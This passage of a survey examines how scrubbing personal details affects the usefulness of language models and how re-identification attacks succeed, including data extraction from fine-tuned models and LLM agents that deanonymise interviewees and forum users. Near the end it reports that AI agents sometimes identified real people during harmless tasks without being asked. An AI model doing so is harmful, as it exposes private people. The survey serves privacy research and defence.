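*Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports an extreme example of this mismatch. The researchers trained a detector on text in which labels such as [PRIVATE_PERSON] had replaced the personal details, then tested it on the original text. Its F1 was 0.000 because it had learned to recognise only the labels.

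Surrogates reduce the problem but don't remove it. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis, 2024) cites two tests of detectors trained on clinical text with surrogates and run on real notes. In one, F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.728. In the other, recall fell from 85% to 50%, mainly because the detector missed places, clinics and full dates. Training a detector is an unusually hard test of scrubbed text because scrubbing changes the words the detector has to learn. Scrubbing should do less harm to a model that drafts refund emails.

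### Chatbots that write placeholders to users

Furukawa and Oprea ran the test closest to the shop's situation. To measure how much a company's own fine-tuning data leaks, they needed personal details that no model could have seen before. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, invented a person behind each one, and had a language model extend the exchange with tasks that call for personal details, such as drafting an email to a doctor or finding a nearby hospital. Each invented person appeared in two or three conversations on average. The researchers then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on these conversations.

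Their attacker starts from a person's name, sometimes with more context, and asks the model to complete a sentence such as "The city of Todd Vasquez is". Ordinary search methods can discard the right answer too early. For example, "12/1" may look likelier than "12/3" even though "12/31" is the likeliest full date. The attack therefore keeps hundreds of unfinished guesses alive and compares them once they are complete, before the re-ranking step described earlier. The table shows how often the right answer was among 50 guesses, before and after fine-tuning on the medical conversations:

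| Model and attacker's knowledge | City | Email address |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, name only | 11.1% → 15.7% | 7.9% → 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, redacted conversation | 8.0% → 22.6% | 9.0% → 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, name only | 2.9% → 8.1% | 5.5% → 13.2% |

Dates of birth hardly leaked, and the attack recovered at most 2.6% of them from Qwen2.5-7B. The Gemini figures come from a weaker version of the attack, because Google's interface shows only the 20 most likely next tokens and doesn't allow the re-ranking. Among Qwen models of different sizes, the largest leaked the most.

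As a defence, Furukawa and Oprea scrubbed the conversations with Presidio and fine-tuned the model again. They give no leakage rates for the scrubbed models, so the experiment shows the cost of the defence but not its benefit:

| | Medical: original | Medical: scrubbed | Legal: original | Legal: scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.37 | 2.47 | 2.25 | 2.37 |
| Word overlap with the reference answer (BLEU) | 25.3 | 24.9 | 27.9 | 25.9 |
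| Similarity in meaning | 0.720 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.735 |
| Placeholder-free answers, on tasks that need personal details | 100% | 64.3% | 100% | 84.8% |

By the first three measures, scrubbing reduced usefulness very little. But on more than a third of the medical tasks that needed personal details, the model wrote a label such as PERSON or DATE_TIME instead of the real detail, even though the user had supplied it or the system had retrieved it. The model learned to do this because the replies it trained on had labels in those places. If Marta asked such a chatbot to tidy up her letter to a clinic, it might sign the letter "PERSON" instead of her name.

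This barely raises perplexity, which averages over every token. A rise from 2.37 to 2.47 is about 0.041 per token on a logarithmic scale. If one token in 50 belonged to a personal detail and the whole rise came from those tokens, each would account for 50 × 0.041 ≈ 2.1, so the model would give the correct detail only about an eighth of its former probability. The small rise in perplexity that Lukas and colleagues found on court cases could likewise reflect a much larger loss on personal details.

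The placeholder measure is good at detecting when a model writes placeholder labels in its answers, but it doesn't check whether the details in an answer are right. A model trained on unscrubbed conversations also passes almost automatically, because it has never seen the labels.

The shop could let the model write labels and have other software fill them in, which works for "Dear [NAME]" if the label is correct. But Furukawa and Oprea found that Presidio often labelled hospitals, law firms and their addresses as PERSON or DATE_TIME, and a model trained on such text may repeat the mistake. The software would then put a customer's name where the clinic's should be.

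### Facts removed by mistake

Presidio's other errors in this experiment show how scrubbing can damage text and still leave personal details in it:

| Type of detail | Recall, ignoring wrong labels | Precision, ignoring wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% |
| Phone number | 99% | 99% |
| Person | 100% | 69% |
| Location | 62% | 56% |
| Date or time | 100% | 13% |

In Furukawa and Oprea's detailed figures, Presidio left 38% of location mentions in the text and masked another 9% under the wrong label. This is slightly better than their description of nearly half the mentions as unmasked.

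For every date it masked correctly, Presidio masked nearly seven other things as dates, including drug quantities and postal codes. "Take 20 mg twice a day" could become "Take [DATE] twice a day", which protects nobody and removes the part a patient most needs. (Some of the supposed errors may have been genuine dates, such as appointments, if the count treated only the invented personal details as correct.)

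Scrubbing can also remove parts of disease names, because many diseases are named after doctors. A detector could mistake "Crohn" for a person and leave "[NAME]'s disease" in Marta's email. If it replaced the name with a surrogate instead, the email could name a disease that doesn't exist. According to Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis, one investigation of Swedish clinical text found that scrubbing affected only about 1% of clinical terms, and later detectors seem less likely to confuse diseases with people. But 1% is an average, and a hospital would want to know which terms were affected.

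### Clinical models trained on scrubbed notes

Such errors ought to harm a medical model, but the largest experiments have found almost no loss. Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data*, started from a general Swedish BERT model and trained it further on 17.9 gigabytes of hospital records. One version used the original notes. Another used notes with surrogates in place of the detected details, and a third left out every sentence in which the detector had found one, which shrank the data by about 19%. The researchers then fine-tuned and tested each version on six tasks. These are the F1 scores on five of them:

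| Task | No hospital notes | Original notes | Surrogates | Sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning diagnosis codes | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
| Finding clinical terms | 0.803 | 0.858 | 0.861 | 0.854 |
| Judging how certain a diagnosis is | 0.635 | 0.732 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| Recognising side effects of drugs | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Finding personal details | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.929 |

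Training on hospital notes clearly helped, and training on scrubbed notes kept nearly all of the benefit. The only noticeable loss was in finding personal details, after the researchers removed the sentences that contained them.

The detector replaced about 84 million spans. At the precision measured on its test data, roughly 9 million of those replacements would have been mistakes, which is only about one for every 300 of the notes' 2.8 billion words. A model can still learn what "fracture" means even if the detector occasionally replaces the word with the name of a town.

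In this experiment, the researchers scrubbed only the text for the additional training and fine-tuned the models on real notes. Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis later scrubbed the text for both stages, training and testing 300 models in 30 combinations. Models trained on scrubbed text at both stages scored 0.825 or 0.832 on diagnosis codes, depending on the detector, against 0.821 for models trained only on real text. Of 150 comparisons across five tasks, 24 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce seven or eight. Some of these differences favoured real text for fine-tuning, but no model trained on scrubbed text at both stages did significantly worse than one trained only on real text.

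This is good evidence for hospitals that want to sort notes or assign codes. These tasks resemble the film reviews because the answer depends on symptoms and treatments rather than on who the patient is. BERT models only label text, so they can't put a placeholder like "PERSON" in a message to a patient. The models fine-tuned on scrubbed notes were also tested on scrubbed notes, so a hospital relying on these results should scrub new notes before giving them to the model.

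### Placeholders against surrogates

The Swedish experiments used surrogates or removed whole sentences, so they don't show how much labels would have reduced usefulness. Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis review two earlier comparisons that included labels, one on three Swedish clinical tasks and one on eight general tasks. Surrogates did the least harm in both, though no method did much harm on the general tasks.

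American clinical models clearly show the effect of training on placeholders, because the public hospital notes in MIMIC-III contain markers such as "[\*\*Doctor Last Name\*\*]". *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019) reported that training on these notes didn't help a model find personal details in other medical records, which contained realistic fake details instead of markers. It suggested putting realistic fake details into the training notes as well.

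Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, replaced 11.2 million markers across the whole collection with surrogates. They then tested two versions of a model on the gap in "Delivering OB: Dr. ___ Pediatrician". The version trained on markers filled it with an asterisk, and the version trained on surrogates filled it with "Jones".

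After fine-tuning on the task of finding personal details, the difference almost disappeared:

| Model | Trained on markers (F1) | Trained on surrogates (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| RoBERTa large | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| XLM-RoBERTa base | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 97.7% | 98.0% |

These scores give rare types of detail the same weight as common ones. Surrogates helped the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa models slightly and did not help the others. The fine-tuning text contained natural-looking names, which probably corrected the habit. A company that trains on labelled text might therefore undo some of the harm with a smaller set of natural examples. Landes and colleagues tested only this one task, and their models don't write replies.

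Training on poor surrogates can introduce new errors. The large RoBERTa model trained on surrogates more often mistook other terms for hospitals, including the company Medtronic and TSH (thyroid-stimulating hormone). Variety seems to matter more than realism. In the test where labels produced an F1 of zero, random surrogates from Faker gave 0.506 on a small matched set of documents, while more natural but less varied ones written by a language model gave 0.346.

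*SurrogateShield* reports that surrogates also outperform labels in chatbot prompts, keeping 94.85% of the meaning against 81.59%, by an automatic similarity score across 1,123 queries. However, a wrong town or date may barely change such a score, and those are the errors that surrogates introduce.

Labels in a datastore can even improve the answers. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency that searches past tickets. Its answers improved after the developers replaced usernames, project codes and similar details with labels. The model had been copying values from old cases into new answers, and with labels it wrote templates for the user to complete. If the developers had used surrogates, the model could still have copied them. In the shop, a chatbot might then give a customer an invented order number from somebody else's record, which looks genuine, whereas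 "[ORDER NUMBER]" is obviously a gap.

So labels suit stored examples whose details nobody should reuse, and surrogates suit training text for a model that has to handle real names and numbers. A model trained on surrogates should learn to copy a phone number from a request into a reply, as long as the scrubber puts the same invented number in both.

Developers can also leave the text unchanged and not train the model to predict the private parts. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a public model to measure the perplexity of each short run of tokens, or how unpredictable it is. Perplexity is high for a random password and low for a phrase like "thank you for your email". If a run's perplexity exceeds a threshold, training skips the prediction of those tokens, though the model can still read them as context.

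The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, one of the company's open models, on chats about a programming library. The library was so new that the model could solve none of the test tasks before training, which made any loss of learning easy to see. Each of 100 invented private values appeared in 100 chats. An attacker who had about the first three-quarters of a value and 128 attempts could recover 66.3% of the values after ordinary training, and 2.3% with surprise masking at its strictest setting, where the model still learned the programming tasks. OpenAI's Privacy Filter also preserved performance but did little to stop the extraction. Across the methods, masking more harmless text generally lowered performance, even when the masking left no labels behind.

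This protects only the model, because the passwords stay in the stored files and anyone who copies the files can read them. When Tyagi and colleagues used the same scores to delete personal information from ordinary text, they reached an F1 of at most 0.286, compared with 0.785 for a detector trained for that task.

### The cost for models trained on the whole web

General-purpose models learn from trillions of tokens, and experiments at that scale have tested only very light scrubbing. *Dolma* (2024) describes a public training set of three trillion tokens. Its developers used regular expressions to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in web pages. If a page had five or fewer, they replaced them with special tokens. They dropped pages with more. They then trained models with about 1.2 billion parameters on different versions of the data. Whether they removed the details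 or replaced them made no difference to the models' scores.

That result is unsurprising, because the replacements affected only 0.02% of documents and the removals another 0.001%. It shows that scrubbing contact details from web text barely reduces a model's general ability. The developers left names in, so the result doesn't show how much removing them would reduce that ability.

Names are common in web text, and a model needs many of them. If a scrubber removed every name from pages about radioactivity, the model could still learn what radium is but not that Marie Curie discovered it. Replacing names with surrogates could do more damage than replacing them with labels, because surrogates would teach the model that somebody else discovered it. A detector that leaves the names of public figures in place would avoid much of this loss, but it would have to tell a famous person from a private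 one with the same name.

None of the tests described here measures how much scrubbing names reduces a model's knowledge of well-known people. Pal and colleagues supplied the relevant passage with each SQuAD question, so their scores don't depend on what a model remembers about people, and the clinical tasks hardly involve public figures. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models on web text, with the names scrubbed for only one, and ask both about well-known people.

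## Whether people can be identified from scrubbed text

Removing more of a text makes it less useful, so most scrubbers stop at names, numbers and addresses. The details they leave can still show who the text is about. Re-identification means using those details and outside knowledge to work out who that person is.

### How a few details single someone out

Suppose the shop's scrubber removes only Marta's name and phone number. Her email still says that the writer lives in Hexham, has Crohn's disease and is waiting for a refund. With some invented but plausible shares, the pool of candidates shrinks like this:

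| What the reader knows | Share of the remaining people | Expected number who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Hexham | | 12,000 |
| Has Crohn's disease | 1 in 300 | 40 |
| Is a customer of this shop | 1 in 10 | 4 |
| Is waiting for a refund | 1 in 50 | 0.08 |

Marta matches the description, and each of the other 39 people with Crohn's disease has a 1 in 500 chance of also being a customer who is waiting for a refund. The chance that she is the only match is therefore 0.998³⁹, or about 92%. This assumes that the details are independent, which is rarely true of real details.

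The rarest detail does the most to identify someone. If the scrubber removed the illness and left the town, about 24 people would fit. If it left the illness instead, a reader who knew the shop had 20,000 customers would expect only one or two matches. Many scrubbers have a label for towns but not for illnesses, so they remove the less revealing detail.

The same arithmetic explains why gender, birth date and postal code identify most Americans. In a postal area with 10,000 women and about 29,000 possible birth dates, roughly 71% of the women have a birth date that no other woman there shares. Records of movement are even more distinctive. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that four points in time and space single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset.

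Even when only one person matches the details left in a scrubbed text, a reader needs other knowledge to name them. There is no public list of people in Hexham with Crohn's disease, so a stranger may learn only that the text describes one particular customer. A neighbour who knows about Marta's illness would recognise her at once.

### Three known facts and a scrubbed record

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who has a scrubbed collection and already knows three facts about one person in it, as a neighbour might. The attacker wants to find that person's record and learn what else it contains.

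One study used MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, each of which describes a patient. A language model split every description into single claims, such as the patient's age or one test result. The attacker received three of these claims at random, reworded so that matching exact phrases would rarely work. Software then compared the meaning of each of the three with the claims in every scrubbed record, and picked the record that matched the most of them.

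Finally, a language model scored how far the linked record supported each claim in the original record. People who scored a sample of claims agreed closely with the model. To measure usefulness, the researchers had a model answer the exam questions from the scrubbed descriptions.

| Treatment of the records | Linked to the right record | Information recovered | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
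| Azure's PII tool | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Rewritten by a model, then paraphrased | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| Iterative anonymisation | 54% | 47% | 62% |
| Synthetic records | not applicable | 48% | 61% |
| Synthetic records, ε = 1024 | not applicable | 10% | 42% |
| Synthetic records, ε = 3 | not applicable | 8% | 41% |
| Description removed | not applicable | not applicable | 44% |

In iterative anonymisation, one model guesses personal attributes from the text and another rewrites the text to prevent the guess. The synthetic records have no one-to-one link to the originals, so re-identification can't be measured by counting correct matches.

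Xin and colleagues conclude that current scrubbing gives a false sense of privacy. Their most striking evidence is the 74% for Azure, but the attack recovered only 85% even without scrubbing, and the attacker could infer about 20% from the three facts alone. Access to the records therefore added about 65 percentage points without scrubbing and about 54 with it.

Most of what remained was also medical content, which Azure's tool was not built to remove. The tool looks for details such as names, addresses and dates, and it removed 99% of them by a count that relied on Azure's own detector. A hospital that scrubs notes to train a diagnostic model wants to keep the symptoms, because without them the exam accuracy would fall towards 44%. Revealing symptoms harms a patient only if a reader can tell whose they are, so the linking rate is a better measure of the privacy risk than the 74%.

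The linking rate depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A random claim might be a laboratory result or the sound of the patient's lungs, which few people outside the clinic would have heard about. Xin and colleagues also tried the first three claims in each record, which often give the age, sex and main complaint, and the last three, which are often test results:

| Attacker's facts | No scrubbing | Azure | Iterative anonymisation |
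|---|---|---|---|
| First three claims | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| Three random claims | 92% | 79% | 54% |
| Last three claims | 90% | 82% | 64% |

A colleague is more likely to know the kind of facts in the top row. Against someone who knows those facts, Azure prevented nearly a third of the links and iterative anonymisation more than half. These results are better than the headline figures, but a 62% chance of finding the right record is still high.

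The patients in MedQA are invented, so nobody could have identified a real person. Exam writers also fill each description with findings that point to one diagnosis, which probably makes these records easier to tell apart than routine notes. However, the results were similar on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Scrubbing with Azure lowered the share of correct links from 97% to 82%, and the attacker again recovered 74% of the information, although the three facts alone revealed more than they did on MedQA (35%).

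The experiment is good evidence that people who already know a little about someone can often find that person's scrubbed record and read the rest. It doesn't show that a stranger could identify the people in the records, because the attacker starts with a known person and assumes that person's record is in the collection.

### Replacing the records with synthetic ones

For the synthetic rows in the first table, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the patient descriptions, had it write new ones, and treated those as the version to release. With ordinary fine-tuning, the new descriptions still revealed 48% of the information in the originals. DP-SGD, the noisy training method described earlier, gives a privacy guarantee that also covers everything the model writes. With it, the new descriptions revealed 10% or less, which is below what the attacker could infer from the three facts alone.

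The text became much less useful. The exam model did slightly worse with these descriptions than with none, even though GPT-2 was given the question and the correct answer when it generated them. In one description, an invented patient's physical examination "reveals no abnormalities" but then finds tenderness throughout the back and limbs. On WildChat, the mix of conversation topics at ε = 3 was further from the original than an even spread across all topics would have been.

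The result for ε = 1024 is odd because the formal limit at that setting, a factor of e¹⁰²⁴, is no limit in practice. The protection must come from how clipping and noise affected this small model rather than from the guarantee. Xin and colleagues say their results reflect one implementation, and that newer methods may keep more of the text's usefulness. The shop could consider testing its software with synthetic emails, but this evidence gives it little reason to train a model on them.

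### Guessing what the scrubber removed

Another kind of attack tries to fill the gaps left by scrubbing. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* tested this on 127 hand-scrubbed judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. For each gap, software searched a library for related passages, and a small language model used them to guess the missing words. The software put each guess into the text before moving to the next gap, so a correct date could help it identify a place.

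The order mattered less than the researchers had expected, but combining the guesses from several orders helped. So did a version of the model that reasons before it answers. This was the share of gaps that their best overall method filled exactly:

| Attacker's library | Direct identifiers | Indirect identifiers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, legal reports and similar text | 6.6% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
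| The original judgments | 81.5% | 55.2% | 57.2% |

With general background material, the attacker recovered indirect identifiers more easily than names, presumably because the surrounding text contains clues to a date or a place but rarely to a name. With the original judgments, the attacker could look up the names. The general background material also included articles that a language model had written from the original judgments, so it may have revealed more than the public web would.

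These figures reflect the limits of the attack more than the strength of the scrubbing. The software filled only 57% of the gaps even with the original judgment, where an attacker could read the missing text directly. A larger model might do much better. Filling a gap also doesn't always identify anyone, since a recovered date may fit many cases.

### From online posts and interviews to names

Language models have made it much easier to draw conclusions from indirect identifiers. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment about walking over to see the "left shark" after final exams. The phrase refers to a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show, which took place in Glendale, Arizona. The comment names no place, so a detector finds nothing to remove, but a model that can connect the phrase to the show can infer where the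 writer lived.

*Beyond Memorization* (2023) measured this ability on real Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess at an attribute was correct up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of having people do the same work. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, the test used 520 profiles and eight hand-labelled attributes, including age, income and place of birth. The survey adds that people can make the same inferences, but more slowly.

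Newer systems can identify people by name as well as infer their attributes. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, where people post their careers under their real names. They had a language model summarise each user's posts and remove names, links and account handles, but keep employers and interests. An AI agent with web search then tried to name each person, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly.

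They also ran a larger test without web search, in which models tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among 89,000. When the researchers accepted only guesses confident enough to be right 99% of the time, they still found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older matching method. The amount of text mattered a great deal. In a test on film discussions, they linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. (Here they accepted guesses that were right 90% of the time.)

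These forum users had revealed who they were, so they had little reason to keep identifying clues out of their posts. Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rates may overstate how often people who want to stay anonymous can be identified.

Interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025 offer a more realistic test. The company had partly redacted 1,250 conversations with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) found that 24 of the scientists mentioned published work. An agent traced six of them to specific publications, for less than 50 cents per attempt. Some of these publications were theses, which have a single author. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

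In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. Nobody can fully verify such matches without asking the participants, so they also built a test with known answers. They had a model write 822 realistic interviews, each based on the public web pages of a different person who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions.

| Text | People identified | Share of the whole set |
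|---|---|---|
| Hacker News profiles (Lermen and colleagues) | 226 of 338 | 67% |
| Interviews based on public web pages (Wen and Li, best model) | about 397 of 822 | 48% |
| Scientists' interviews (Lermen and colleagues) | 9 of 125 | 7% |
| Scientists' interviews (Li) | 6 of 125 | 5% |
| All the released interviews (Wen and Li) | 43 of 1,250 | 3.4% |

The rates differ mainly because the sets contain different kinds of people. People with an extensive public presence are easy to find, but even capable agents failed to identify most of the ordinary professionals in the released interviews. Customers writing about refunds would probably be even harder to identify, because few of them publish anything that matches their emails. But an agent can attempt every record, and 3.4% of a large collection is a lot of people.

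Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 of their invented interviews, from which they had already removed people's names. At least one of 12 attacker set-ups had solved each interview.

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average success of the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then a paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing spans chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks | 2.64% | 35.1% |
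| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Presidio found little to mask, because a job description combined with a project and a time span may contain no name. After Presidio ran, at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Falsifying details worked better, although some attackers noticed the contradictions and attributed them to transcription errors. The researchers chose which details to falsify from a list of each person's known attributes, which a scrubber wouldn't normally have.

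Mistaken identifications can also cause harm. When the right person appeared in the search results but the agent chose another answer, it named an innocent person 81.6% of the time.

### Rewriting until a model can no longer guess

A language model that can spot revealing details can also help remove them. Staab and colleagues built a method for doing this, which Xin and colleagues tested under the name iterative anonymisation. One model guesses the author's attributes from the text and explains which words revealed them. A second model rewrites those words, and the first model guesses again. The cycle ends when the first model can infer nothing more or after a fixed number of rounds.

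Repeating the guess in each round catches clues that duplicate one another. For example, if someone writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and that they are 25 now, removing only one of these remarks leaves the other to reveal their age.

On 426 real Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original text and 66.3% after Azure had scrubbed it. It inferred 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting and 41.6% after five. Without the explanations, the figure after five rounds was about ten percentage points higher. GPT-4 both guided the rewriting and acted as the final attacker, which may make the method look more effective than it is, though Staab and colleagues say that checks with other attackers supported the result.

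Some attributes are much easier to hide than others. GPT-4 could infer the writer's city in 24.6% of cases after scrubbing with Azure and 1.3% after three rounds of rewriting, but it could still infer the country in 46.1%. Hiding the city matters more for privacy, because knowing only the country leaves millions of candidates. Some of the remaining correct guesses rely on stereotypes. A post about lipstick suggests that the writer is a woman even if she never mentions gender, and removing that clue would mean removing the topic.

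The rewriting loses some meaning. In one study, 50 participants rated how well the text kept its original meaning. Their ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three. Azure's output scored only 0.47, and participants also found it much harder to read.

The method covers a fixed list of eight attributes, which explains its weaker results on medical records, where a test result can be as revealing as an age. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried to fix this with a system called AURA. First, a model with web search lists the details that could identify the person in the text. AURA then masks those details, drafts several sets of replacements, and chooses the set that reveals the least. If there is a tie, it chooses the set that keeps the most useful content.

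They tested it on 53 of Anthropic's released interviews in which an earlier attack had found a specific person or small group. Three AI agents with web search attacked each version. "Content kept" is the share of links between an interviewee's background and views that a reader could still recover:

| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
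| One short request to a language model | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Word-by-word private rewriting, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Word-by-word private rewriting, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

AURA offers the best balance here, but the simple request did surprisingly well. Its wording mattered, because a longer prompt that also listed what to preserve kept 96.5% of the content but left 23 to 33 people identifiable. With only 53 interviews, small differences between methods may be chance. Only private rewriting offers a formal guarantee, and a stronger agent might identify people these three missed.

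AURA's first step also creates a privacy risk, because it puts the unscrubbed text into a model that searches the web. The shop could get much of the benefit for Marta's email by using a model on its own computers. That model might change "Hexham" to "the north of England" and "Crohn's disease" to "a health condition", and the email would still explain why she can't come to the shop.

### When the text has to come out of a model first

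The attackers in these experiments already hold the scrubbed text. Someone who can only query a language model must first get the text out of it, so the risk for a given email is

Pr(email leaks and writer is identified) = Pr(email leaks) × Pr(writer is identified, given the leak)

Suppose an attacker can extract 1% of the scrubbed emails from the shop's fine-tuned model and identify the writers of 4% of those. The attacker can then identify the writers of 0.04% of all the emails, or 40 in a collection of 100,000. The 4% is close to the rate for Anthropic's interviews, and the rate for short emails might be lower. Models also tend to reproduce fragments, and the film experiment suggests that identification is much harder with less text.

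A datastore offers less protection because it returns whole passages. If another customer in Hexham asks about refunds for people who are ill, the chatbot may show them most of Marta's scrubbed email, and that customer may know her. Anyone who copies the entire store is in the same position as the attacker in the experiment by Xin and colleagues. Rewriting indirect identifiers is therefore more urgent for a datastore than for training text.

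The model that reads a scrubbed passage might also identify the person itself. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong et al., 2026) found that AI agents sometimes linked scattered clues to a real person during harmless tasks, without being asked to identify anyone. Three of the models that Wen and Li tested identified 15–28% of the interviewees without web search, using what they had learned in training, though these models had been told to try. This risk falls mainly on people who already appear in public text, so it is small for most of the shop's customers but larger for a well-known politician treated at a hospital.

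## What deployed systems and audits show

In most of the experiments so far, the scrubbers removed names, and many also removed dates and places. Developers who train models on web text tend to remove much less. Several openly documented training sets leave every name in place, and some leave phone numbers as well.

### Scrubbing rules in open training sets

FineWeb is a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens that other projects build on. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), its developers anonymised email addresses and public IP addresses before releasing it. *GlotCC* (2024) describes a corpus for minority languages that was scrubbed with the same software, which replaces each email address with a dummy such as "email@example.com" and each public IP address with one of six that didn't respond when the developers tested them. They left phone numbers alone because the patterns for detecting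 them matched too many other numbers.

FineWeb-2, the multilingual version, follows the same rule. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model that uses FineWeb-2, acknowledges that names and phone numbers may still be present and mentions a form for requesting their removal. The form helps only people who know their details are in the dataset.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss language model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developers used patterns to search for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers. They skipped mathematics and code because patterns raise too many false alarms there. A software version such as 4.12.0.3 has the same form as an IP address. *The German Commons* (2025) describes a corpus of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, whose developers combined patterns with Presidio.

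Two other projects used language models to detect sensitive text. Developers trained their own detector for *StarCoder* (2023), a model that writes code. The team behind *Olmo 3* (2025), an open general-purpose model, used an existing model to classify whole PDF documents. For ROOTS, the multilingual corpus behind the 2022 model BLOOM, developers instead used pattern matching on the web pages.

The last column of this table supposes that Marta's message had ended up in each corpus and that the detector worked as intended:

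| Corpus | Detector | What it looks for | What happens to it | Marta's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS (web pages) | Patterns | Email and IP addresses, social media handles, phone and other long numbers | Replaced | Loses the phone number |
| StarCoder | Trained detector | Names, email and IP addresses, passwords, keys | Replaced | Loses the name |
| Dolma | Patterns | Email and IP addresses, phone numbers | Up to five replaced; with six or more, the page is dropped | Loses the phone number |
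| FineWeb | Patterns | Email and public IP addresses | Replaced | Unchanged |
| Apertus | Patterns | Email and IP addresses, IBANs | Replaced, except in maths and code | Unchanged |
| German Commons | Patterns and Presidio | Email, IP and web addresses, phone, card and IBAN numbers | Replaced | Loses the phone number |
| Olmo 3 (PDFs) | Prompted language model | Documents that reveal sensitive facts about a specific person | Document dropped | Dropped |

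None of the span-by-span rules would remove "Hexham" or "Crohn's disease". *Dolma* addresses such details to a small extent by dropping pages with many phone numbers and email addresses, because those pages were likely to reveal other kinds of personal information too.

The rule for Olmo 3 comes closest to covering indirect identifiers. The developers started with 160 million PDFs and removed any that contained government ID numbers or login details. They also removed documents that linked medical, biographical, location, employment or educational information to a specific individual. They used Google's Gemma 3 12B to check the documents, but it processed only the first page of each. A report that described a named patient on page 30 would pass this step, though a later one might catch it.

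### What it takes to remove names

The StarCoder project shows how much work a better detector requires. The developers paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to mark personal details in 12,000 files of code, and used the results to train a small NER model. They compared it with patterns on a held-out part of the files:

| Kind of detail | Patterns: precision | Patterns: recall | Trained detector: precision | Trained detector: recall |
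|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96.2% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| IP address | 71.3% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Access key | 3.6% | 49.2% | 62.4% | 80.8% |

Patterns work almost as well as the trained detector for email addresses, but they are nearly useless for keys, because more than 96% of what they flagged as keys was something else. The trained detector also found 97.4% of names, which the patterns didn't cover.

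The finished corpus probably contains more missed names than that figure suggests. To reduce false alarms, the developers added a rule that a name must contain a space, so "Marta" on its own would not be removed. The published scores seem to predate this rule. They also depend on incomplete labels. When the developers checked 300 files by hand, they found the paid annotators had marked only 89% of the names.

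Usernames proved too difficult to detect in code, because the detector confused them with other terms. In discussion threads, the developers used the site's records to find participants' usernames and replaced them with numbered pseudonyms. The usernames of people who were mentioned but hadn't posted stayed in the text. For the successor model, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes rules that varied by source. For example, the developers removed names, keys and email addresses from software documentation, but only email addresses from scientific papers.

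The StarCoder figures suggest that computing time isn't a decisive reason for using patterns on web text, though it is a common one. Running the detector over 815 gigabytes took 800 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one specialised processor). Training the base model took 320,256, so scrubbing added about 0.25%. Fifteen trillion tokens of English text take up very roughly 60 terabytes, which would need about 59,000 GPU-hours at the same speed. That is a lot, but it is less than a fifth of what StarCoder's training used, and training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes far more. A stronger reason to leave names in web text is that a general-purpose model has to learn who public figures are.

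### What the large companies disclose

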